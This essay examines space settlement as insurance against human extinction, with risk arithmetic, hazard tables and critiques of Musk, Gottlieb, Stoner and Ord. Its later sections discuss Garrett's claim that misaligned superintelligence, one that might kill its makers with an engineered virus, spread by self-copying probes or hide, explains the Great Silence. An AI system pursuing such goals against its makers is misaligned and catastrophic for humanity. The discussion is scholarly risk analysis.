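# Space settlement as a hedge against human extinction, and early warning by remote observation

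## What the hedge is meant to do, and the distances involved

Some people propose settling the Moon, Mars or more distant places as a hedge against extinction, so that no disaster on Earth could kill everyone. Writers have defended the idea since the Cold War, and its best-known advocate today is Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. A related idea is that people on one world could watch another from afar, see trouble starting there and act in time. Critics dispute both ideas. Some think the same disaster would destroy the settlements too, some think the money would buy more safety if spent on Earth, and a few think that spreading out would make things worse.

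### Deaths, collapse and extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. The second part of the definition includes cases where people survive, such as a permanent world dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most disasters, even terrible ones, are not nearly severe enough to qualify.

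Three outcomes matter here, from mildest to worst: many deaths, collapse with recovery, and extinction. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people, a few percent of the world at most, and the survivors carried on with the same states, farms and factories. In a collapse with recovery, those systems fail across the world and people take generations to rebuild them. Nothing like that has happened globally. Governments and trade mostly kept going even through the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe and is sometimes offered as a regional case.

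Suppose a million people live on Mars and eight billion on Earth. The settlers are about one eightieth of one percent of humanity, so their safety barely changes the toll of a disaster that kills half the people on Earth. But if a disaster kills everyone on Earth, the settlers are the only survivors. The hedge therefore makes its distinctive difference in the case of extinction, and its value depends heavily on how bad one thinks extinction is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends everything that might have come later. Someone who considers only the harm to people now alive will see the second war as killing a further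 one percent of people, and will think the hedge is poor value for money.

A settlement might also help Earth recover from a collapse by keeping knowledge, seeds and trained people safe and later sending them back. To do this, it would have to outlast the collapse and have ships it could build or maintain without Earth's factories.

### A base and a settlement

A settlement is a community that lives permanently off Earth, unlike a research base, whose crews go home. The roughly ten people now living off Earth are all on bases. NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026) gives seven residents for the International Space Station on 2 December 2026. China's station, Tiangong, had three. According to Xinhua's *Shenzhou-23 spaceship returns, marking China's first joint spaceflight with foreign astronaut* (2026), three astronauts landed on 30 November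 and left three others aboard, one of whom is due to stay for a year. Both stations orbit a few hundred kilometres up, which is less than the distance from London to Edinburgh. Nobody has stood on the Moon since 1972. The next mission in the American lunar programme, Artemis III, will be a docking test in low Earth orbit, and Artemis IV is to make the return to the surface, according to NASA's *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026).

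People have lived aboard the International Space Station continuously for more than 26 years without it becoming a settlement (NASA, 2026). Crews return to Earth, one of them after 237 days, and the station depends on supplies from the ground. Two cargo ships that arrived within a week of each other in late 2026 carried nearly nine tons in total, according to NASA. That is well over a ton for each resident, though a good part of it was scientific equipment. One of the ships brought about 11,000 pounds, and NASA (2026) expects it to leave in May 2027, filled with waste, and burn up during reentry.

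Tiangong's life-support systems make oxygen by splitting water, remove carbon dioxide from the air and process urine. Global Times' *Shenzhou-23 crew prepares for ‘space rendezvous’ as Shenzhou-24 mission nears launch* credits this recycling with reducing the station's dependence on deliveries. The systems cannot make a new pump when the old one fails. The returning crew also brought back wheat, sweet potatoes and mint from the station's vegetable garden, which is an early step towards farming in space.

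A self-sufficient settlement could survive and grow even if nothing ever arrived from Earth again. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (Gottlieb, 2019) requires a space colony, by definition, to be self-sustaining and independent of Earth. A Martian town of several thousand people could have schools, a hospital and a graveyard and still fall short of this standard because it imported its microchips and most of its medicines. If Earth's industry disappeared, the town would survive only until it ran out of something it could not make. A town with ten years of spares could outlast a five-year interruption, so a dependent settlement might survive a collapse from which Earth recovered quickly, but if people on Earth went extinct, stockpiles would only delay the town's own end.

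A settlement needs births to grow, but there is little evidence on whether humans can reproduce away from Earth. Xinhua reports that, in research aboard Tiangong, spaceflight roughly halved the differentiation efficiency of laboratory-made human primordial germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm. Those cells were weightless, whereas Mars has more than a third of Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether that is enough for human reproduction.

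### Local and shared disasters

Settling a second world protects against extinction only if the disaster is local, meaning it can destroy one world's population without reaching the others. A shared disaster, which researchers call a correlated risk, strikes all settled worlds together or spreads from one to the rest.

Nuclear war on Earth is a local disaster. If it ever threatened the whole species, it would probably do so through soot that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests, and that soot would stay in Earth's atmosphere. A nearby supernova, by contrast, would be a shared disaster, because Earth and Mars are very close together compared with their distance from other stars. The same burst of radiation would hit both planets at almost the same time, though people under several metres of Martian soil might fare differently from farmers on Earth.

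War is harder to classify as a local or shared disaster. The philosopher Ian Stoner argued that a Mars colony would not insure against war at all, because people would carry the habit of war with them. In response, Gottlieb granted that Martians might fight a nuclear war of their own, but argued that a war on Earth need not break out on Mars as well. He is right as a matter of logic, since the hedge requires only that Mars be able to stay out of Earth's wars. But a war on Earth could spread to Mars if the warring powers each owned towns there, or if a Martian government had taken a side.

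How much a second world lowers the risk of extinction depends on whether the main dangers are local or shared, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that over some long period a local disaster has a 10 percent chance of wiping out the people on any given world, a shared disaster has a 2 percent chance of wiping out everyone everywhere, and these chances are independent. With Earth alone, the risk of extinction is about 12 percent. A self-sufficient second world lowers it to about 3 percent, because extinction then requires either the shared disaster or a local disaster on both worlds. If the shared disaster instead has the 10 percent chance and each local one 2 percent, the risk with Earth alone is still about 12 percent, but a second world lowers it only to about 10 percent, and a hundred more would barely lower it further. Much of the disagreement over settlement is about which of these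 cases is closer to the truth.

### How far away the other worlds are

| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way light time | Travel time with present rockets | Launch windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 384,000 km on average | about 1.3 seconds | about 3 days | several days in most months |
| Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 9 months | about every 26 months |
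| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | about 40 trillion km | about 4.2 years | about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe | no practical limit |

One-way light time is how long a signal travelling at the speed of light takes to get from one place to another. It equals the distance divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and no engineering can shorten it. Spacecraft travel times are less fixed, since better engines could reduce them.

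The distance to Mars varies widely because Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the two are sometimes on the same side of the Sun and sometimes on opposite sides. The same alignment returns about every 780 days, so launch windows are about 26 months apart. The route that needs the least fuel is half of an ellipse touching both orbits and takes about 259 days. A somewhat more powerful launch shortens the trip. NASA's Perseverance rover, for example, took 203 days, leaving Earth on 30 July 2020 and landing on 18 February 2021.

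For people living on Mars, the timing of launch windows matters more than the distance from Earth. If settlers discover that they need a particular valve the day after a window closes, they can tell Earth within 22 minutes, but the valve will wait about two years for a launch and then spend most of another year in flight. Help can reach the Moon in days if a rocket is ready, but being closer also makes the Moon more exposed to trouble on Earth.

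Gottlieb argues that Mars could guard against a global pandemic simply because it is so far away. This is a fair point for most diseases, because an infected traveller would usually fall ill during the months of flight, before meeting any settlers. Distance does not give the same protection against threats that can travel by radio, such as harmful software, which would arrive in minutes without waiting for a launch window.

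Gottlieb also thinks Mars is a better site for a second home than the Moon, even though the Moon is closer. A Martian day lasts a little over 24 hours, while a lunar day lasts about four weeks. Mars has plenty of water ice and a thin atmosphere, which blocks some radiation and supplies gas for pressurising buildings. He adds that Mars would be worth settling even if it were not the final refuge, because it could serve as a fuel stop on the way to somewhere safer. He concedes that distance makes settlement harder, and the last row of the table shows how much harder. People would have to reach another star to be safe from a disaster that engulfed the whole solar system, and with present rockets the trip would take longer than all of recorded history.

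### Where the idea came from

The modern argument grew out of the fear of nuclear war. In 1980 Louis Halle, a former official of the US State Department, argued in "A Hopeful Future for Mankind", published in *Foreign Affairs*, that colonies in space would preserve humanity through a global nuclear war. Such fears were already influencing space policy. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* discusses an essay in which Peter Westwick links activist groups on the left and the right to the start of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to build missile defences in space.

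The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the idea a statistical form in *Nature* in 1993. If an observer sees something at no special moment in its lifetime, there is a 95 percent chance that the moment falls within the middle 95 percent of that lifetime. In that case its future will be between one thirty-ninth and 39 times as long as its past. A species about 200,000 years old would therefore have a 95 percent chance of lasting between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott later applied the same reasoning to human spaceflight, which was 46 years old in 2007 and so, by his method, had an even chance of ending within another 46 years. He concluded that people should settle Mars while they still could. The method is weak because it uses only a thing's age and ignores everything else known about it. The worry that human spaceflight could end is better founded, since countries do abandon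 expensive programmes.

Others reached the same conclusion from different dangers. Stephen Hawking warned in 2001 of "too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet", and was particularly concerned about engineered biological weapons. Michael Griffin, then the administrator of NASA, said in 2006 that "the history of life on Earth is the history of extinction events". Musk had founded SpaceX in 2002 to build rockets, with the settlement of Mars as its long-term aim. These advocates emphasised different threats but proposed the same remedy. A sympathetic reader will say that insurance should work this way, since a policy that covers only the most recent kind of disaster is not worth much. A sceptic may suspect that some advocates wanted to go to space first and found the reason afterwards. That would not make the reason wrong, but it is grounds for checking it against each hazard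 separately.

There are now four competing views. Some people think spreading out is sound insurance against disasters in general. Others think it would protect people from misaligned AI in particular, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Some opponents think the same effort would save more lives if spent on Earth, while others think settlement would create its own dangers, including war between worlds. The four groups disagree about whether a settlement could survive without Earth and how soon, whether a hostile AI would stop at one planet, how early people on another world could see trouble, and what they could do if the warning came late.

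## The case that spreading out is insurance

People who regard space settlement as insurance apply to humanity a rule that engineers apply to aircraft and data centres. Engineers keep a second copy of anything they must not lose, in a place where one accident cannot destroy both. The astronomer Milan Ćirković writes in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He is referring to Earth's biosphere, which remains a single system however many shelters people build inside it.

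### What its defenders claim

Musk starts from the value of consciousness. At Davos in January 2026, he said people should assume that conscious life is extremely rare and may exist only on Earth, and so must do everything possible to preserve it (Fortune, 2026). The hazards he names vary. In a conversation with the German politician Alice Weidel, he spoke of thermonuclear war, asteroids and the five mass extinctions in the fossil record, and guessed that settlers on Mars would one day come to Earth's rescue (Business Today, *‘There will be chances when...’*). In a later interview, he added a superintelligence that "goes rogue" and proposed storing a copy of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space (Entrevue, *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*). Such an archive would need no settlers and would help people rebuild after a collapse,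 but it would be useless after an extinction. To guard against extinction, Musk sets the same standard as the philosophers, that Mars must sustain itself "even if the resupply ships from Earth stop coming" (quoted in Firstpost).

Critics have told Musk that many dangers could follow people to Mars. He replied on X that he had always known this, and he claims that a second world lowers the risk. *Musk on Mars* (Basenor, 2026) dates the reply to 25 July 2026. A Russian news report on the posts, *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* (2026), gives his two reasons: the voyage of about six months works as an automatic quarantine, and the minutes a signal takes to reach Mars might leave time to stop a digital attack. He added that safety was not his main motive and that exploration inspires him far more, which sceptics can cite if they suspect that the safety argument came second.

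Astronomers made the same argument when considering whether to search other galaxies for the waste heat of alien industry. Such a search would find little if spacefaring species usually destroy themselves. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) argues that self-destruction is a danger only during the short time when a species can kill itself and has nowhere else to live. A single self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would serve as a "lifeboat" from which people could repopulate Earth after a war on one planet, a change of climate or an asteroid strike. Even on this optimistic account, a colony on Mars would not protect against larger disasters. People would have to settle a nearby star to remove the danger of extinction from a war between planets or a catastrophe with the Sun. They would be protected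 against supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, the most violent explosions of stars, only after spreading across a large part of the galaxy.

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Practical Ethics, a blog by Oxford philosophers, replies to The Economist, which had dismissed the worry about extinction as "claptrap" because neither diseases nor wars kill everyone. The post accepts that natural hazards are small. Mammal species last about a million years on average, and humans are unusually numerous and adaptable, so the natural risk of extinction is probably no higher than one in a million per year. The post puts much more weight on hazards that people make. A century ago there were no nuclear weapons or designer pathogens, and the coming centuries will probably bring more such inventions. Most defences work against one danger each, but a refuge on another world could help against a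 danger that nobody has thought of yet. This generality is the insurance argument's greatest strength. The post leaves open whether space is the best way to spend the money.

### A formula for survival

The invented numbers in the comparison of local and shared disasters come from a short formula. Suppose there are *n* self-sufficient worlds. Over some period, let *q* be the chance that a shared disaster kills everyone, and *p* the chance that a local disaster kills everyone on any given world.

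Humanity can end in two ways. A shared disaster ends it with chance *q*, however many worlds there are. With chance 1 − *q* there is no shared disaster, and then humanity ends only if every world suffers a local one. If the local disasters are independent, the chance of that is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Adding the two gives:

chance of losing everyone = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 5 percent.

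| Worlds | Calculation | Chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 | about 5.1% |
| Any number | 0.05 + a little more | never below 5% |

The second world removes 8.55 percentage points of risk, and each further world removes a tenth as much as the one before it, so the third removes less than one point. Settling more worlds cannot bring the total risk below the shared risk *q*, so once there are two worlds, cutting *q* from 5 percent to 4 percent reduces the total risk more than settling a third.

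Practical Ethics claims that a second world would at least halve the total risk to humanity, before it considers joint risks that might strike both. This understates the benefit for local disasters alone, since with *p* at 10 percent the risk falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. It may overstate the benefit for all disasters together, because the total risk then halves only if *q*, the chance of a shared disaster, is below about 7.4 percent. Roughly, a second world halves the total risk when shared disasters are somewhat less likely than local ones.

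The formula also treats all worlds as equally robust, but a young settlement would be more fragile than Earth. If Earth has a 10 percent chance of losing its people and Mars has a 50 percent chance, the risk to humanity is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.75 percent. Even that settlement would remove about a third of the 14.5 percent risk humanity would face without it. But the relevant figure for Mars is its chance of failing after Earth has lost its people. For a settlement that depends on spare parts from Earth, that chance is 100 percent, and the risk to humanity returns to 14.5 percent.

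Much also depends on whether survivors can resettle a lost world, which the formula leaves out because it covers only one period. Suppose that each world has a one in a thousand chance per year of losing its people to a local disaster, and that there are no shared disasters. One world would last 1,000 years on average. With two worlds, the first loss would come after about 500 years, since either could fail, and the other would last another 1,000. The total of 1,500 years is a modest gain for the cost of settling a planet. If survivors can resettle the empty world in 50 years on average, the expected lifetime rises to about 11,500 years, because humanity ends only if the remaining world fails during one of those short gaps. Wright and colleagues use a similar condition, saying that expansion can continue as long as colonies launch successful ships more often than they die out. A Martian town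 that could survive alone but never send people back to Earth would give only the smaller benefit.

### Which hazards would stop at one world

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates are considered judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also include catastrophes that leave people alive.

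| Hazard | Local or shared | Main reason | Ord's estimate for a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | local | one impact strikes one world | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | local | ash and sulphur stay in Earth's air | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear winter | local, unless the war spreads | soot stays in Earth's air | 1 in 1,000 (nuclear war) |
| Engineered pandemic | in between | ships could carry it, but slowly | 1 in 30 |
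| Nearby stellar explosion | shared | all the planets receive the same radiation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Physics accident | depends on the accident | some would consume one planet, others everything | no separate figure |
| Tyranny | in between | rulers could extend their power by ship and by trade | no separate figure |
| Misaligned AI | shared, in most writers' view | it could send copies by radio and build spacecraft | 1 in 10 |

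Asteroid impacts are the clearest case for space settlement as a hedge, but one of the weakest reasons to hurry. Ćirković gives the traditional figure for an impact large enough to cause extinction, about one in 100 million per year, which is equivalent to Ord's estimate of about one in a million per century. The figure is less certain than this agreement suggests because, as the risk researcher Seth Baum has objected, hardly anyone has studied how many people would survive such an impact. Ćirković puts the probability of the largest supervolcanic eruptions at about twice that of the impact, which is roughly one-fiftieth of Ord's figure for supervolcanoes. Published estimates therefore differ widely even for a hazard with a geological record.

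Together, Ćirković's two figures imply an extinction-sized disaster about once every 33 million years, while Earth may stay habitable for about a billion. He concludes that people who never leave Earth will see only a tiny fraction of that time, which follows from his numbers. This supports leaving at some point in the next few million years.

Ord places war, disease and tyranny between the local and the shared hazards, because each of them, if it occurs on one world, becomes more likely on others. A nuclear war on Earth, for example, might spread to other worlds even though its soot would not.

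A nearby supernova would hit both Earth and Mars, but it would harm Earth largely by damaging the ozone layer and letting in more ultraviolet light from the Sun. Settlers on Mars would have no such layer to lose and would already live and farm behind shielding, so they might survive even if people on Earth died. A shelter on Earth with its own food supply would have the same advantage. Ćirković also mentions a stray black hole or neutron star crossing the solar system, and sees space colonisation as the only remedy. If the object disturbed the orbits of several planets, the colonies would have to be around other stars.

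Physicists have considered several ways an experiment might go wrong, all of them very unlikely. A strangelet, a hypothetical particle that turns ordinary matter into more of its own kind, might consume Earth but leave Mars intact. Vacuum decay, in which space itself drops to a lower energy state, would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy every settlement it reached without warning, so no settlement policy could protect against it. Ćirković regards the possibility of vacuum decay as pure speculation and thinks people should not worry about it.

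If a permanent dictatorship took over Earth, a free settlement elsewhere would keep another future possible. Wright and colleagues think distance favours freedom, because rulers find it hard to coordinate or coerce people who are far away. Their argument is strongest for settlements around other stars, where messages would take years to arrive. Ćirković calls the delays within the solar system "rather trivial", and a government on Earth that controlled the supply ships could still put pressure on settlers on Mars. The settlers also might not be free to begin with, since whoever ran a colony's air supply would have great power over everyone living there. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb accepts that the limits of life in a colony could encourage authoritarian rule, and he expects liberty there to look different from liberty on Earth.

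Defenders of the insurance argument accept that it is weaker for AI. Practical Ethics concedes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to spare one world, and Ord thinks a misaligned AI would probably affect every settled world.

Christopher Lankhof, who assessed settlement as a defence against existential risk in 2022 for a Swiss research fellowship, sorted the hazards similarly. He counted supervolcanoes among the dangers that a second planet would reduce immediately and rogue AI among those it would leave unchanged. He also noted that a local catastrophe can affect other worlds. If Mars buys its medicines from Earth, runs Earth's software and borrows from Earth's banks, a collapse on Earth will cause a crisis on Mars. Settlers can cut such ties, but a settlement would need them to be affordable, and Lankhof treats safety and economic viability as a trade-off. Whether a hazard is local or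 shared therefore depends partly on policy, and a prosperous Mars that trades heavily with Earth could be worse insurance than a poor but more self-sufficient one.

### Whether the voyage would work as a quarantine

Engineered pandemics have the second-highest figure in the table, and they could be either local or shared. The case for settlement as insurance therefore depends a good deal on Musk's claim about the six-month voyage.

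He is right about most known diseases. Symptoms of influenza appear within about four days of infection and those of Ebola within three weeks, so the voyage lasts more than eight times as long as Ebola's usual maximum. On a crowded ship an infection could pass between passengers for weeks, but the crew would notice, and the settlers could keep the ship in orbit until the outbreak was over. The quarantine would need to be strict. In 1875 measles reached Fiji aboard a British warship and killed perhaps a quarter of the islanders, who had no immunity. People who had lived apart on Mars for a generation might be just as vulnerable to illnesses that are routine on Earth.

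The wait between launch windows would protect a Mars settlement from a pandemic more than the length of the voyage would. If a pandemic began on Earth just after a window closed, nobody could carry it to Mars for about two years, and by then doctors on Earth would know much more about it. The settlers would hear the news within minutes and could isolate themselves by refusing visitors and goods.

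Carriers without symptoms are harder to deal with. Someone with untreated HIV usually feels well for about ten years, and tuberculosis can lie dormant for decades. A six-month voyage would reveal neither without a test, and doctors can test only for what they know or suspect. Natural diseases that stay hidden this long tend to spread slowly. It is an open question whether anyone could build a pathogen that stays hidden as long as HIV and spreads as fast as influenza, but a person who wanted to kill everyone would have a strong reason to try. Practical Ethics notes that human attacks, unlike natural hazards, can be designed to get around people's defences.

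A pathogen could also arrive in cargo, with no crew to fall ill on the way. The British military tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the spores kept the island closed until 1990. Six months in a cold hold would do little to spores like those. A pathogen could also threaten a settlement without infecting people. Ćirković notes that some pathogens can attack plants as well as animals, and a blight that arrived with a shipment of seed could starve a town that lived on a few greenhouse crops.

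Distance might give no protection against the deliberate release of a pathogen. An attacker could send a sealed vial to Mars with an accomplice, or release the same agent on both planets on the same day. If Mars had machines that could make DNA to order, as any self-sufficient medical industry probably would, the attacker could send the genetic sequence by radio instead.

The protection is also specific to Mars. In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon and that the company's mission was unchanged, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. The Space Review quotes him explaining that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two. Such frequent, short trips would speed up construction, but two days is shorter than the incubation period of most infections, so a lunar city would have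 to quarantine visitors in isolation wards, as an island on Earth could.

Ord's figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. The calculation treats AI, at 10 percent, as fully shared. It treats nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, supervolcanoes and asteroids, which total about 0.3 percent, as fully local. With engineered pandemics added at 3.3 percent, the risk with Earth alone is about 13.3 percent. A self-sufficient second world as robust as Earth would lower this to about 10.1 percent if the quarantine always worked, 10.4 percent if it failed one time in ten, and 13.0 percent if it never worked. On these numbers, nearly all the benefit of a second world this century would come from stopping engineered diseases, and protection against the hazards usually associated with the hedge, especially asteroids, would add almost nothing.

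The calculation overstates the hedge's value in one way, since no self-sufficient settlement exists or will exist for much of the century. It may also understate it, because it leaves out unforeseen hazards, which Ord puts at 1 in 30 and which could be of either kind. Other forecasters give quite different totals. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate prediction, put it at 1 percent. Both groups rated AI the largest single hazard, at 3 percent for the experts and about 0.4 percent for the superforecasters. A second world would protect against a larger share of the total risk if an AI catastrophe would stay on one planet, or if AI is not much of a danger.

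### Buying insurance before the danger is visible

Ian Stoner, the philosopher who argued that a Mars colony would not insure against war, thinks people should not settle Mars at all, because settlers would destroy things that scientists ought to be able to study undisturbed. He accepts that a strong enough reason could override the duty to leave Mars undisturbed, but denies that human survival provides one. He argues that a colony would help only against disasters that come from outside Earth and strike Earth alone, such as asteroid impacts, and he doubts that even the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs would wipe out humans. The dinosaurs died, he says, "because they lacked blankets". He considers better asteroid detection and seed banks more sensible than a colony.

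Gottlieb replies with a thought experiment. Archaeologists find a new pyramid at Giza containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but they can reach the vial only by destroying the pyramid. He expects most people to say they should go ahead. He argues that the survival of the species matters more than a cure for cancer, so if the cure justifies destroying the pyramid, survival justifies disturbing Mars. He thinks the answer stays the same if the attempt will probably fail, or if the vial holds only one ingredient of the cure, which corresponds to using Mars as a step towards a better refuge. On the point about blankets, he says the real alternative to a space programme is an enormous set of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, and choosing between those is harder.

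This is a good answer to Stoner's claim about scientific conservation. It is a much weaker argument that settling Mars would make people safer, because Gottlieb assumes from the start that settlement gives humanity its best chance of long-term survival. He admits this near the end, saying that a full defence would have to compare the costs and benefits of settling Mars with those of other measures, including smaller nuclear arsenals and action on climate change. Until someone makes that comparison, he claims only that settling Mars is permissible and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do it.

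Gottlieb compares settlement to health insurance, which sensible people don't wait until they are dying to buy. If astronomers found an asteroid ten years away, it would be far too late to start building a settlement that could survive without Earth. He is right about the lead time, but the risk of waiting depends on the hazard. On Ćirković's figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes, putting off settlement for a century would expose humanity to an added risk of about three in a million, which few people would spend much to avoid. The case for starting now therefore has to rest on dangers that people create. Of those given large probabilities, engineered disease might get through a settlement's quarantine, and AI might reach the settlement without a ship.

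## The case that separate settlements would protect against AI

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that a second world would help protect against misaligned AI. Most defenders of the insurance argument concede that it would do little. Garrett starts from the Great Silence, astronomers' name for the absence of any sign of technology beyond Earth after more than sixty years of looking. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars must be almost impossible to get past, and he named it the Great Filter. Garrett proposes that the filter is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He thinks most civilisations build it before they have properly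 settled a second planet, and do not survive it.

### A race between two technologies

Garrett sees danger at two stages. Before AI outgrows human control, he expects rival powers to build it into their weapons, and machines that decide in seconds could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and AI. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. He doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because he cannot see what a superintelligence would gain from slow, fragile bodies.

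Both dangers are worst while people and AI share one planet, and Garrett expects AI to advance faster than people can settle elsewhere. AI is mainly a problem of computing, and AI systems can help to improve themselves, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries, and he argues that civilisations fall in the interval.

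Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, points out that Garrett's argument assumes other civilisations follow our path to superintelligence. Ours is the only civilisation we know of. A species whose planet had weaker gravity, or a habitable neighbour, might settle a second world long before it built a computer. A few such exceptions would not weaken Garrett's warning to humanity, but they matter to his Great Filter argument because such a filter has to stop nearly every civilisation.

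Garrett claims that if a species has spread to several outposts and one falls to misaligned AI, the others may survive and can "immediately learn from these failures". Garrett also claims that researchers could use distant outposts to study advanced AI without putting the whole species at risk.

### One or two civilisations in the galaxy

Garrett checks his idea against the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

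*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*t × *L*

The first three terms are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets in each such system. Astronomers know these fairly well, and their product is about 0.1 per year. The next three are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, intelligence and technology. Nobody knows these, and Garrett assumes an optimistic 0.1 for their product. A new radio civilisation then appears about once a century, and *N* is about 0.01 × *L*, where *L* is the number of years a typical one transmits.

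If AI ends civilisations 100 to 200 years after they take up radio, *N* is one or two. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett suggests an even shorter lifetime of 80 years, from 1960, when people could first exchange signals between stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligence. That gives an *N* of 0.8. *N* includes us, so there may well be no other civilisation to hear.

The result fits the silence, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the silence. Garrett based *L* on a guess about AI on Earth, not on observations of the sky, and other guesses fit just as well. He notes that biologists favour values many orders of magnitude smaller for the three unknown fractions. If the product of those fractions is one in a million, civilisations could last a million years each and *N* would still be only 0.1.

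Much larger values of *N* would also fit the search results. If civilisations transmitted for 10,000 years, *N* would be 100, and the nearest would typically be several thousand light-years away in a galactic disc about 100,000 light-years wide. Garrett himself says that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. The searches so far could hardly have shown whether civilisations die after 200 years or after 10,000.

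### If the AI outlived its makers

The absence of anything much larger than a radio signal is more informative. An AI that destroyed its makers could go on to spread from star to star, and astronomers might see its engineering from far away. Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that if hostile AI were a major part of the filter, we should see other civilisations' AIs spreading across the universe, or we should already be dead.

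Garrett concedes part of this, saying that a post-biological civilisation, one made of machines, would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further support for an early filter. But an AI that killed its makers and carried on could become that kind of civilisation. For AI to explain the silence, it usually has to die with its makers, and Garrett's conclusion does mention the end of both. A war between military AIs might destroy both, but his other example, an engineered virus, would leave the superintelligence in control of the planet.

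To explain the silence, a filter must also come before the invention of probes that copy themselves from local materials, as *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out. Otherwise, the probes would keep spreading without their makers.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026), an independent researcher, estimates how little energy such spreading would take. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of collector near Earth receives from the Sun in nine hours. It would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever built a space industry that AI could run and extend by itself.

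Yet he expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes and modest workshops instead of giant structures around stars. Astronomers could easily miss such expansion, which weakens the objection to Garrett. Ivliev replies that some artefact should have turned up in or near the Solar System, but present telescopes could not find a dormant 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt.

An AI might also stay quiet on purpose. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. The hypothesis holds that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and any of them might suddenly leap ahead in technology, so the safest course for each is to hide and to destroy any others it finds. If so, the galaxy could contain many silent AIs. Naudé recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution against them, whereas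 Garrett wants strict regulation. The lack of detected signals fits both accounts, so it is a poor guide to AI policy.

Garrett's case has some support that he does not mention. The AI catastrophe that best fits an empty sky is one in which the AI perishes too, and a self-sufficient settlement would have a good chance of surviving that. An AI that expands without limit would be much worse for the settlers, but astronomers would also be most likely to have noticed it. So if the empty sky is evidence about AI at all, it is slight evidence for the kind of catastrophe that settlement would help against. An AI that survives and hides would also fit the empty sky, and it might or might not tolerate a settlement on Mars.

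### Rare life, other disasters and brief signals

None of this matters if there have hardly ever been civilizations for AI to destroy. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) explains that if life very rarely begins, the filter is behind us and the silence is no cause for alarm. This is why Bostrom wrote that he hoped Mars was sterile. If explorers found microbes there that had arisen independently of life on Earth, life would seem to begin easily, and the filter would be more likely to lie at a later step, perhaps one humanity has yet to face.

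Ivliev surveys several other explanations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that, given the uncertainties about biology, it is quite plausible that we are alone in the observable universe. Geoffrey Landis suggests that colonisation may stop in many directions and leave large regions empty, because ships have a limited range and some colonies never send out others. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum think fast-growing civilisations may collapse, so that the survivors are those that expand slowly or not at all.

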